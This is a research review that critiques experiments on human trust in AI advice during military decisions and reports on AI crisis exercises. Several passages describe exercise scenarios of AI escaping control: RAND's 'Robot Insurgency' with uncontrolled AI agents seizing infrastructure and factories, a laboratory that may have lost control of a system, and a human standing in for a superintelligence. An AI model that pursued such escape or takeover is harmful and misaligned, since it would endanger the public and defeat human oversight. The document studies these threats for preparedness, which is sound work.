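It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but doing so had no benefit in this experiment because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The cadets had only a one-line description of the system and no record of its performance. An officer who judges real software the same way depends on whoever wrote the description.

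### What the aversion figures count

Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice, but the figures behind this conclusion probably measure something else.

Under the paper's definition, participants follow advice only if they switch their answer to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as hostile, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer. Because the cadet didn't switch, the round would count as a rejection of correct advice, and therefore as algorithm aversion, even though the cadet and the AI agreed.

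The paper describes selecting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals suggest that it also included rounds in which the AI agreed. The analysis covers only the five easier rounds each participant played, and AI advice appeared in about four out of nine rounds. That should produce about 524 rounds with advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the reported totals of 516 and 1,592. Excluding the rounds in which the AI agreed would have cut those totals roughly in half.

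The paper's count of rejections is also too high. It counts 229 cases of aversion, and the AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, the AI would have corrected them in only about 59 of those rounds. Even if the cadets had ignored every correction, the other 170 cases would be rounds in which they kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

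The 44.4% and 45.1% therefore can't show which group was more likely to reject good advice. They also can't support the paper's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias. A fair measure would use only the rounds in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. The two groups might be quite different on that measure.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Its text reports 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, while its tables report 23% and 14%. The tables cover only rounds with advice, but this can't explain the difference, because adding the rounds without advice would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. The 23% matches the rate that Horowitz and Kahn reported for all nine countries.

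In both sets of rates, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups still holds. The absolute rates are uncertain, including those for well-tested and less-tested advisers, which appear to come from the lower set.

### Were the cadets and civilians comparable?

The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the young public, which suggests there was reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Horowitz and Kahn originally defended testing the public by arguing that there was no such reason.

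With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. The public's scores also varied only slightly more than the results of five coin tosses. Many of them may not have learned the task, or may not have tried very hard.

The public's apparent automation bias could partly be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by following advice that is right half the time, and would gain a lot if the advice were as good as "extensive testing" implies. The cadets could more often identify the answer themselves, so they had less reason to follow the advice.

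Skill might also explain why the cadets paid attention to testing, since the most accurate members of the public in the nine-country survey did too. The cadets' response was proportionally stronger, but Kahn and colleagues compared these rates without adjusting for skill.

The cadets' advantage remained after the wrong-advice figures were adjusted for practice scores. But a score based on five answers, many of them guesses, is a poor measure of skill, so the adjustment can't fully correct for differences in skill. A longer practice session would allow a fairer comparison between cadets and civilians who are equally good at identifying aircraft.

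The surveys were also three years apart, with the public taking part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had come into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But the experiment also measures willingness to take an AI's advice. Three years of using chatbots could have made civilians more trusting, or more familiar with AI mistakes.

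Nationality also complicates the comparison, because the cadets attended an American academy, the public came from nine countries, and the main analysis doesn't adjust for country. If each country contributed equally, only about 78 of the 702 civilians were American. The results can't show whether West Point cadets differ from students at an ordinary American university, the comparison that would be most informative about military education.

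Knowledge of AI is not a convincing explanation either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets had moved further along the Dunning-Kruger curve, toward accurate judgment. Their average background score was 0.41, which is almost exactly where reliance on AI peaks in the earlier model, but past the peak in the raw averages. The two papers calculate the score slightly differently, so neither comparison is exact. But AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice in the comparison of cadets and civilians.

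The safest conclusion is that these cadets were much better than these civilians at resisting wrong advice about aircraft. Military training may explain the difference, but so may skill, effort, nationality or the date of the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training caused it.

### Random advice on whether to kill

People follow an AI much more often when they can't check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 undergraduates in charge of a simulated drone and then repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults. A robot advised participants on whether each target was an enemy or a civilian. It warned that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know its advice was random.

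In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After the robot gave its opinion, the participant could change the identification, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The briefing included pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

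| Result | Undergraduates | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

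Following the robot greatly reduced accuracy. When it disagreed with them, the online adults ended up less accurate than a coin toss. But the robot agreed in half the trials, and people nearly always kept their answers in those, so the loss across all trials was about half the loss in the trials with disagreement, or roughly 9 percentage points for the undergraduates and 12 for the adults.

These rates are far higher than the 23% in the nine-country survey partly because the studies count differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the adviser disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn also counted those in which it agreed. Random advice on a question with two answers disagrees half the time, so if nobody switched after agreement, people in the nine-country survey switched after about 46% of disagreements. People were still more willing to follow the robot, but the gap is much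 smaller after this adjustment.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might have been expected to spot a faulty robot, since it disagreed with them half the time. That seems a lot to expect of people who never learned who had been right. The online adults were wrong in 35% of trials, so even a perfect robot would have disagreed with them about four times in twelve, compared with six for the random one.

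The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so the people who gave too much weight to a robot's random advice might have given a colleague's the same weight. The robot's appearance had little influence. A life-size humanoid was no more persuasive in the room than on a screen. Online, a machine that displayed its advice in a text box changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for an animated humanoid.

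Confidence made more difference. When the robot disagreed, people who kept their answers had an average initial confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who switched. Participants also switched more often if they thought the robot was intelligent. This suggests they were trying to get the right answer rather than simply being polite to the robot or obeying it.

When deciding whether to fire, participants had about twice the odds of going against their first identification of a target if they had identified it as enemy rather than civilian. This matters for escalation because a faulty AI might talk people out of an attack more easily than into one.

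That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't mean that restraint was always the safer choice. According to the instructions, sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. If Norland's decision-support system misclassified a real attack as a power failure, a cabinet with this tendency might accept that assessment too readily.

In these experiments, the undergraduates, who were 21 on average, followed the robot's recommendations less often than the online adults, who averaged 42. Age may not be the cause, because the undergraduates were also better at the task and did it in a laboratory.

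### When cadets ignored the AI

AI advice had no detectable effect on 81 Australian cadets in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. The cadets watched realistic video clips of about 20 seconds each and acted as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot.

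Some clips had labels, either correct or incorrect, like those that image-recognition software puts around people and objects. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw for themselves, and that a warning about inaccurate labels may have made them skeptical. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since the robot in the drone experiments also warned that it could be wrong.

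The cadets sometimes needed help. If the published estimates for one set of clips are read as an ordinary logistic model, they imply that cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera, so they would have shot most of the people with cameras. If correct labels did nothing to prevent this, the cadets were ignoring help they badly needed, which is algorithm aversion.

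In the same clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% interval runs from about a third lower odds of a correct choice to about 50% higher.

| Participants | What they could check | Effect of contrary or incorrect AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Australian cadets (Dobos and colleagues) | The person on video | No detectable effect |
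| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | The aircraft, for a few seconds | Changed a right answer about 11% of the time (estimate) |
| Young public in nine countries (Kahn and colleagues) | The aircraft, for a few seconds | Changed a right answer about 35% of the time (estimate) |
| US undergraduates (Holbrook and colleagues) | Only their memory of a symbol | Changed any answer 58% of the time |
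| US adults online (Holbrook and colleagues) | Only their memory of a symbol | Changed any answer 67% of the time |

Across these studies, people relied on AI more when they had less evidence of their own, which fits the results for skill and confidence. In a real crisis, Norland's foreign minister can't inspect Sudland's intentions the way the head of the grid can inspect a transformer, so the minister may depend much more on the software's assessment.

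The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways. The Australian cadets showed no detectable response to labels even in blurrier clips, where they needed more help. They also decided only once, with the label already on the screen. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants gave an answer, heard an adviser contradict it and then answered again. Being asked twice may itself make people switch, but neither task included rounds in which people answered twice without advice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

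### Advice about values

In a crisis, an AI might also advise on questions that have no factual answer, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested this with 62 American military cadets, who spent three months doing command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in a hypothetical war. Saving all the civilians would mean 6 million deaths in total, while saving all the soldiers would mean 4 million.

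After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. About half changed their answers (20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their first choice.

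The two kinds of assistant look equally persuasive, but the groups were small, so the true difference in the share of cadets they persuaded could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. Also, no group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they had thought about the problem for longer.

The cadets' written explanations were a poor guide to how much the assistants influenced them. Several cadets advised by a robot questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet they changed their answers as often as the cadets advised by a human. Very few in either group said they were simply following the assistant's advice. Most said they wanted to save lives or protect civilians, so a reader of these explanations alone might not realize the advice had mattered.

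Advice about values doesn't always change behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed how they divided the money. Real money might explain why they were harder to persuade than the cadets, who were choosing between imaginary deaths. The experiment had nothing to do with security, but it is another case of people liking an adviser without being swayed by it.

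### What people say and what they choose

In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in February, 79% of American respondents said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Three-quarters said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

In the drone experiments, participants made every final decision and knew that the robot was fallible, yet most changed their answers when it disagreed. The public clearly prefers human control, but having a person make the decision doesn't ensure independent judgment.

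Other research asks the public to evaluate military AI without using it. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three experiments on how a system's autonomy affects Americans' support for using force, their trust in the system and how much they blame a drone operator when a mistake kills civilians. These attitudes could influence what governments allow, but they don't show what the same people would do if they were operating the system.

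The aircraft and drone tasks also force people to choose an answer, but a cabinet can admit that it doesn't know who caused a blackout. That uncertainty may be the best reason to wait before retaliating. AI advice could make it harder to admit. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could decline to answer general questions were less willing to do so when they had access to AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. If the same happened in Norland, a confident but mistaken report could lead ministers to think they had to blame somebody.

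No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given students or members of the public AI advice in a crisis scenario and then let them choose whether to escalate. The drone study comes closest, but its participants could only fire or leave, and there was no rival government to respond. The moral dilemma involved a war that had already begun.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give Norland's crisis to several hundred students and several hundred older adults, and separately vary whether the AI is right about the cause of the blackout and whether it recommends force or restraint. Some participants would get a second chance to answer without any advice. Everyone could see the photograph of the burned-out transformer and could answer that they didn't yet know who was responsible. The results would show whether people are as reluctant to accept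 an AI's advice to attack another country as they were to fire on someone they had first taken for a civilian.

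## AI crisis exercises with students and mixed groups

Most AI crisis exercises that include students are tabletop exercises with no comparison group, so they can't measure how much an AI's advice changes a decision. But they let players take actions that no questionnaire would have listed. One of the best documented is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about governments and companies competing to build advanced AI.

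### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with an unstructured role-play in 2017 and developed it into a structured game two years later. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes four teams, usually with two or three players each. Two teams run governments, such as those of the United States and China, and the other two run technology companies. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

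Each turn, a team decides where to put its AI research. One line of technology covers language and modeling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Both advance through levels toward what the designers call "radically transformative AI," which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The team also invents up to two policy actions. A government might, for example, nationalize a company or propose a treaty. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

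Suppose a company tells the American team that it has slowed down, but secretly puts all its resources into reinforcement learning. The Americans use one action to make a safety treaty with China and the other to hack a Chinese laboratory. The facilitator announces the treaty, resolves the hack in private and has to decide on the spot whether China notices.

New AI products also create "concerns," harmful side effects that players can use actions to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but some outcomes make everyone lose.

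### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play. In most games, the companies' AI advanced faster than the governments could deal with its consequences. Governments tended to react to the last problem, and those that did plan often didn't plan far enough ahead.

An earlier version of the paper, which Axios quotes, describes a race between the companies as the general pattern. Companies emphasized safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. International agreements also recurred, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

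The racing is the least surprising of these findings, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players could have prevented this but usually failed to. Their failure is hard to interpret, since a government with two actions per turn may fall behind because it runs out of actions rather than ideas.

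The military attacks are more interesting as evidence about escalation, because players chose force when they could have chosen any other policy. But "sometimes" is too vague to establish how often the attacks happened, since it could mean three games or fifteen.

Gruetzemacher also told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. He may well be right, but the games can't show this, because nobody randomly assigned different American governments to otherwise identical games.

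The facilitators' conclusions came mostly from memory. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games to refresh their memory. Each facilitator separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's own views. The three then grouped their answers on a shared online board and discussed the results.

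The facilitators wrote their answers separately, which was sensible because it kept the most confident one from setting the agenda. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three accounts still weren't independent, because the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years.

The missing forms are a bigger problem for estimating how often something happens in these games. Suppose military threats appeared in 12 of the 17 forms, or 71%. The share across all 43 games could still be anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on what happened in the other 26. Facilitators may also be more likely to write up a dramatic game than a dull one.

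### Players who knew about AI

At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so the players were not a sample of ordinary people. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in these fields. In another 15, more than half were training to join them, and 14 others had at least a couple of players from either group.

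University courses or student groups accounted for 13 games. At most four games had only beginners, so at least nine of the student games included more experienced players.

The players' expertise was in AI, however, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't classify them by defense experience. Many of the players would probably count as non-experts in defense, like the AI engineer at Norland's table.

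Most of them had also chosen to take part. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, and new groups generally heard about the game by word of mouth. This could bias the results either way. People who fear an AI race might try harder to avoid one, or they might expect everyone else to race and decide they had better race too.

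Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the players' knowledge as an advantage because it makes their actions more realistic. That is reasonable if the purpose is to explore plausible futures, but much less helpful for finding out what the public would do.

### University exercises

In April 2025, Georgia Tech piloted a half-day simulation with a bioattack, cyberattacks and rising international tension. The university's AI Safety Initiative designed it with the Model UN group. The players were mainly faculty, though Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* quotes an undergraduate researcher who took part. Players represented governments and companies, and the organizers flooded them with invented press releases and intelligence reports.

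In a simulation directed by Parv Mahajan, the player representing China closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns after a preliminary World Health Organization report described AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The measures caused confusion and economic instability around the world. "There's just no way I could have predicted that response," Mahajan said. Meanwhile, the player representing OpenAI used the tension over Taiwan to push for military contracts.

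One move by one player is too little evidence for Mahajan's view that China's "extreme response" revealed a great deal about how unprepared countries might react. The player may have been copying recent history, since China closed its borders in 2020. The designers could still use the move by adding a border closure to the next version. Georgia Tech reports no measurements of escalation or trust in AI.

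Four days after Georgia Tech's exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology ran one at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington for people from government, industry, universities and research institutes. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later saw signs of foreign interference and learned that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

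The players debated how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate. The institute doesn't report what they chose or how many took part. It quotes one participant, Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." That could be important, but a participant may not know about every government plan, so someone would have to check with the agencies.

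*A Simulation Exercise on Tackling AI-triggered Crisis* (Sun, Jin and Zhao, 2025) provides the clearest record of undergraduates handling an AI crisis. Two public relations classes of about 20 students each responded to a scenario in which a fictional fashion magazine had published product reviews by made-up authors with AI-generated portraits. Students drew lots to become crisis managers, board members or journalists. The managers had an hour to propose a strategy, get the board's approval and write their statements. A press conference followed in the next class session.

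In one statement, the students apologized, said they had removed the AI-generated reviews and put the product reviews editor on leave, and promised to form an AI ethics committee. *Sports Illustrated*, whose scandal inspired the exercise, had been more defensive. Its publisher disputed that the articles were AI-generated and said they came from an outside company.

Students may be more willing than executives to admit fault, but these students had already studied a theory that recommends an apology in this kind of crisis and warns against denial. They also knew their classmates would critique the answer, and they had no lawsuits or advertisers to worry about. One student wrote that they almost chose denial until discussion pointed them toward a more accommodating strategy, so the group may have improved at least one decision.

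Sun and colleagues measured how much the students thought they had learned. Average ratings on five questions ranged from 3.98 to 4.18 out of 5. Students in the crisis manager role gave the highest ratings, but the differences between roles were not statistically significant. With so few students, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between managers and journalists only if it was roughly 0.8 points or more, and the largest gap was 0.61. Students can also enjoy an exercise and feel prepared without making better decisions.

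No 2026 exercise with students or the public appears to have detailed published results. The largest one identified is Cyber Badger, in which 120 software security students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison faced an AI-enabled ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in March. The university's *Cyber Badger 2026 Explores AI-Enabled Cyberattacks* (2026) names the federal agency that wrote the scenario and the FBI, National Guard and power company staff who helped, but doesn't report what the students decided.

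This was a missed opportunity. Dividing 120 students into teams of five would give 24 teams, half as many as in the Stanford crisis game. Using the same decision form for five years of classes could settle much that a single class can't.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of a similar exercise with specialists. The researchers ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the president's top national security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours, with no preparation.

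In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and they don't communicate or reveal their goals.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
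|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government. Some came from the Treasury, State and Commerce Departments, so they may not have had defense careers. The group was still far more familiar with AI policy or national security than a typical class of students.

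The players' main problem was not knowing who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act forcefully to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States would find it very hard to do both at once. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of military communications.

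They also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could do it. Companies own many of the systems, and some robots might come from abroad. In both runs that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought people might need to destroy robots themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

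Smith and colleagues don't compare run 3, which consisted mostly of junior analysts, with run 4, which consisted entirely of officials, though doing so might have revealed something about expertise. They report whether an issue came up in one run, two runs or all of them, but not which ones. They also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs, so even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the players.

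RAND has used the same general method elsewhere. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a different AGI scenario, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials.

### Finding gaps and counting choices

An uncontrolled exercise can be a good way to find gaps, because one example may be enough. If Norland's cabinet decides to disconnect the port's computers and nobody at the table knows who has the authority to order it, the prime minister's office should check the law afterwards, whether or not this cabinet was typical.

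Even without a control group, repeating an exercise can reveal problems that a single session misses. Only one of RAND's four groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they were relying on to coordinate the response. If each group had a one-in-four chance of noticing this, a single session would miss it 75% of the time, and four sessions would all miss it about 32% of the time. One-off university exercises probably miss many such problems.

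Estimating how often groups would escalate is much harder. If none of four groups ordered a military attack, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as about 53% (one-sided 95% limit). RAND's players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses. This is a good hypothesis, but testing it would require telling some groups that more attacks were likely and others that they weren't.

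Exercises in which a person plays the AI have a further limitation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took that role in an exercise run by the forecasters who wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he admits that a real superintelligence would probably come up with better plans than he could. A win for the human teams in such a game, where they face a human player and dice rolls, is therefore no reason to expect them to beat a superintelligence.

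### Organizers' influence on the results

Tecott's warning about adjudicators is especially relevant when players can propose anything. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators decide how a nationalization turns out and how safe an advanced AI system is. A facilitator who thinks AI safety is very difficult might rule that a hurried system goes out of control, while another would let it work. The catastrophe would then partly reflect the facilitator's opinion, even if the players alone decided to hurry.

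Professional wargamers have long worried about this. In the title of a 2013 article, Stephen Downes-Martin called adjudication the devil in the machine. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies traditional wargame adjudication to evaluations judged by AI, lists that article.

Organizers can also influence players before the crisis begins. At the Johns Hopkins event, participants first discussed the institute's own research on AI risks, including malicious use and system failures, which may have led them to pay more attention to those dangers during the simulation. One of Intelligence Rising's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. That is a good reason to run a game, but it could make facilitators more inclined to steer it toward a catastrophe.

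Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed the game, ran it, recruited new facilitators through their professional networks and wrote the paper, and that these people steered the game's stories both explicitly and implicitly. They still think their observations are useful to people new to AI risk. The observations do seem useful for identifying kinds of problems, but not for estimating how common those problems would be.

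RAND influenced the findings partly by asking its notetakers to record important uncertainties, capabilities that players wanted and plans that the government should prepare, including needs that the discussion only implied. A report based on those notes will naturally list many things the government lacks. A player's view that existing plans were adequate would have been harder to record under those instructions.

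After four runs, Smith and colleagues say they will need many more before judging which policies to recommend. They plan to give some future players new capabilities, such as rapid attribution of the attack, to see whether these help. Assigning the capabilities to groups at random would turn the exercise into an experiment.

Organizers tend to publish the best stories, which creates another bias. A border closure and a joke about military contracts make a more interesting news item than three players agreeing to wait for more intelligence. Sun and colleagues print six student comments, which they call a small sample, and all six are favorable. Readers can check those comments against the ratings from all the students, but the Georgia Tech and Johns Hopkins accounts include nothing comparable.

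As a partial remedy, each player could privately write down a preferred action and how confident they were that the AI's information was correct, both before and after each turn's discussion. This would take about five minutes per turn. If organizers published every answer along with the players' backgrounds, readers could see whether the junior analysts had wanted to attack China more often than the officials, and whether the discussion had changed players' minds.

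## AI crisis exercises with diplomats and international officials

No published experiment appears to have put diplomats and defense specialists through the same simulated AI crisis. Diplomats take part in AI exercises, but organizers usually mix them with other officials, technologists and academics, and report what the group discussed instead of what each person chose. The best evidence on how diplomats' choices differ from soldiers' comes from research that didn't involve AI.

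### Governments that relied on the developer

In each of RAND's 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played the members of a national cabinet. Shamir and colleagues describe a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

In the first turn, the cabinet had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but using it meant admitting a governance failure and acting against a company the state treated as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor released a model with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem.

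The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Norland's cabinet would be in the same position if only employees of the company that sold the software could tell whether the 80% estimate was reliable.

This dependence was at least partly a premise of the exercise, since any cabinet without its own testers has to ask the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, also helped develop the exercises, so the organizers had probably thought about the problem beforehand. The officials' proposed remedies are more informative. They wanted independent technical expertise, and they saw public funding and procurement as ways to make developers share more.

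The officials also spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because nobody had agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Their delay may have come from the lack of a rule rather than from a cautious temperament.

Communication was also difficult. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They thought international cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

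### Disruptions to shipping and computer systems

In August 2026, about forty people from a dozen Asia-Pacific economies responded to a simulated AI disruption to shipping and trade in Dalian, China. They came from governments, businesses, universities and think tanks. Luo and Miailhe (2026) report that every participant individually recorded in each of three rounds how concerned they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Few exercises collect individual answers like these.

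Concern and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, but understanding of the cause stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that a response will start too late if the plan requires a confirmed cause first. That is sensible advice, but the designers controlled when players received information about the cause, so the delay in the game doesn't show how long a real diagnosis would take. Luo and Miailhe don't publish the ratings or break them down by profession.

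They also list as a finding that the disruption came from ordinary efficiency-seeking, with each system doing what its operator intended, but this was part of the scenario. Their observation about cooperation is more relevant to diplomats. Although the exercise took place alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, cooperation across borders was improvised and late because the players had no agreed channel for communicating.

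In a July 2026 exercise in Geneva, "Regional Diplomacy and AI Incident," regional groups also faced an AI-enabled disruption to shipping. The organizers don't appear to have published any results, so it isn't yet clear whether the groups responded differently.

Another Geneva exercise, on May 6, involved international officials who weren't diplomats. The UN's computing center recruited cybersecurity and technology staff from UN bodies and other international organizations for a simulation called "Black Box Decisions" (UNICC, 2026). The center divided them into technical and leadership groups, which had to propose responses and defend them as the crisis brought misinformation, disruption and legal problems.

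UNICC describes the topics participants discussed but not what they decided. The exercise could have tested how an assigned role affects decisions if UNICC had put people into the two groups at random and published their proposals. UNICC has run more than 40 exercises for over 1,000 people in two years, so it would have enough participants for such a test.

### Defense attachés against an AI Russia

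*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025 for fifteen defense attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. Defense attachés are military officers who represent their armed forces at embassies. They work among diplomats, but their careers are in defense, so they count as specialists here.

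In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with an escort from its Northern Fleet. The attachés played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The AI's instructions gave weights to different Russian institutions, with the highest for the Putin regime, and penalized moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home.

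Each turn, the countries submitted their own priorities and then had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, NATO did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. Under this rule, officers who all favored action could end up delaying because they wanted different actions.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that portrayed Norway as the aggressor and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to remain assertive, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

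So even a group with military careers didn't agree on action. The split may have followed national interests, but Wolfe doesn't report which countries took which side or publish the priorities they submitted.

The attachés recognized the AI's combination of legal claims, deniable operations and measured military pressure as typically Russian. Some said that the speed of its responses kept them under pressure. But four outside experts on Russia thought the AI was too rational, since it never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate. Participants also saw it as a weakness that the AI seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did.

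This restraint contrasts sharply with the frequent nuclear use in Payne's simulations, but an obvious explanation is that the AI's instructions penalized escalation. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that a game's instructions can determine whether a model escalates.

The attachés also complained that they couldn't interpret Russia's intentions, partly because the AI didn't explain its choices well. A real Russian government wouldn't explain its reasoning to NATO either, but it might use private contacts between leaders to make threats or test a compromise. The AI never did this, so the game gave the attachés little chance to show how they would handle the most diplomatic part of a crisis.

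The AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but Latvia's attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. Wolfe lists this error as a limitation of the AI, but also counts inventing a legal framework as a success, because it forced the allies to debate how to respond.

Both judgments are reasonable, so it is difficult to use the game as evidence about trust in AI. When software plays a government that makes dubious legal claims, players can't tell a software error from a deliberate lie. Latvia's attaché might have corrected a human playing Russia in the same way, but the institute didn't run the game with a human in that role, so there is nothing to compare the attachés' reactions to the AI with.

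### What officials want from an AI adviser

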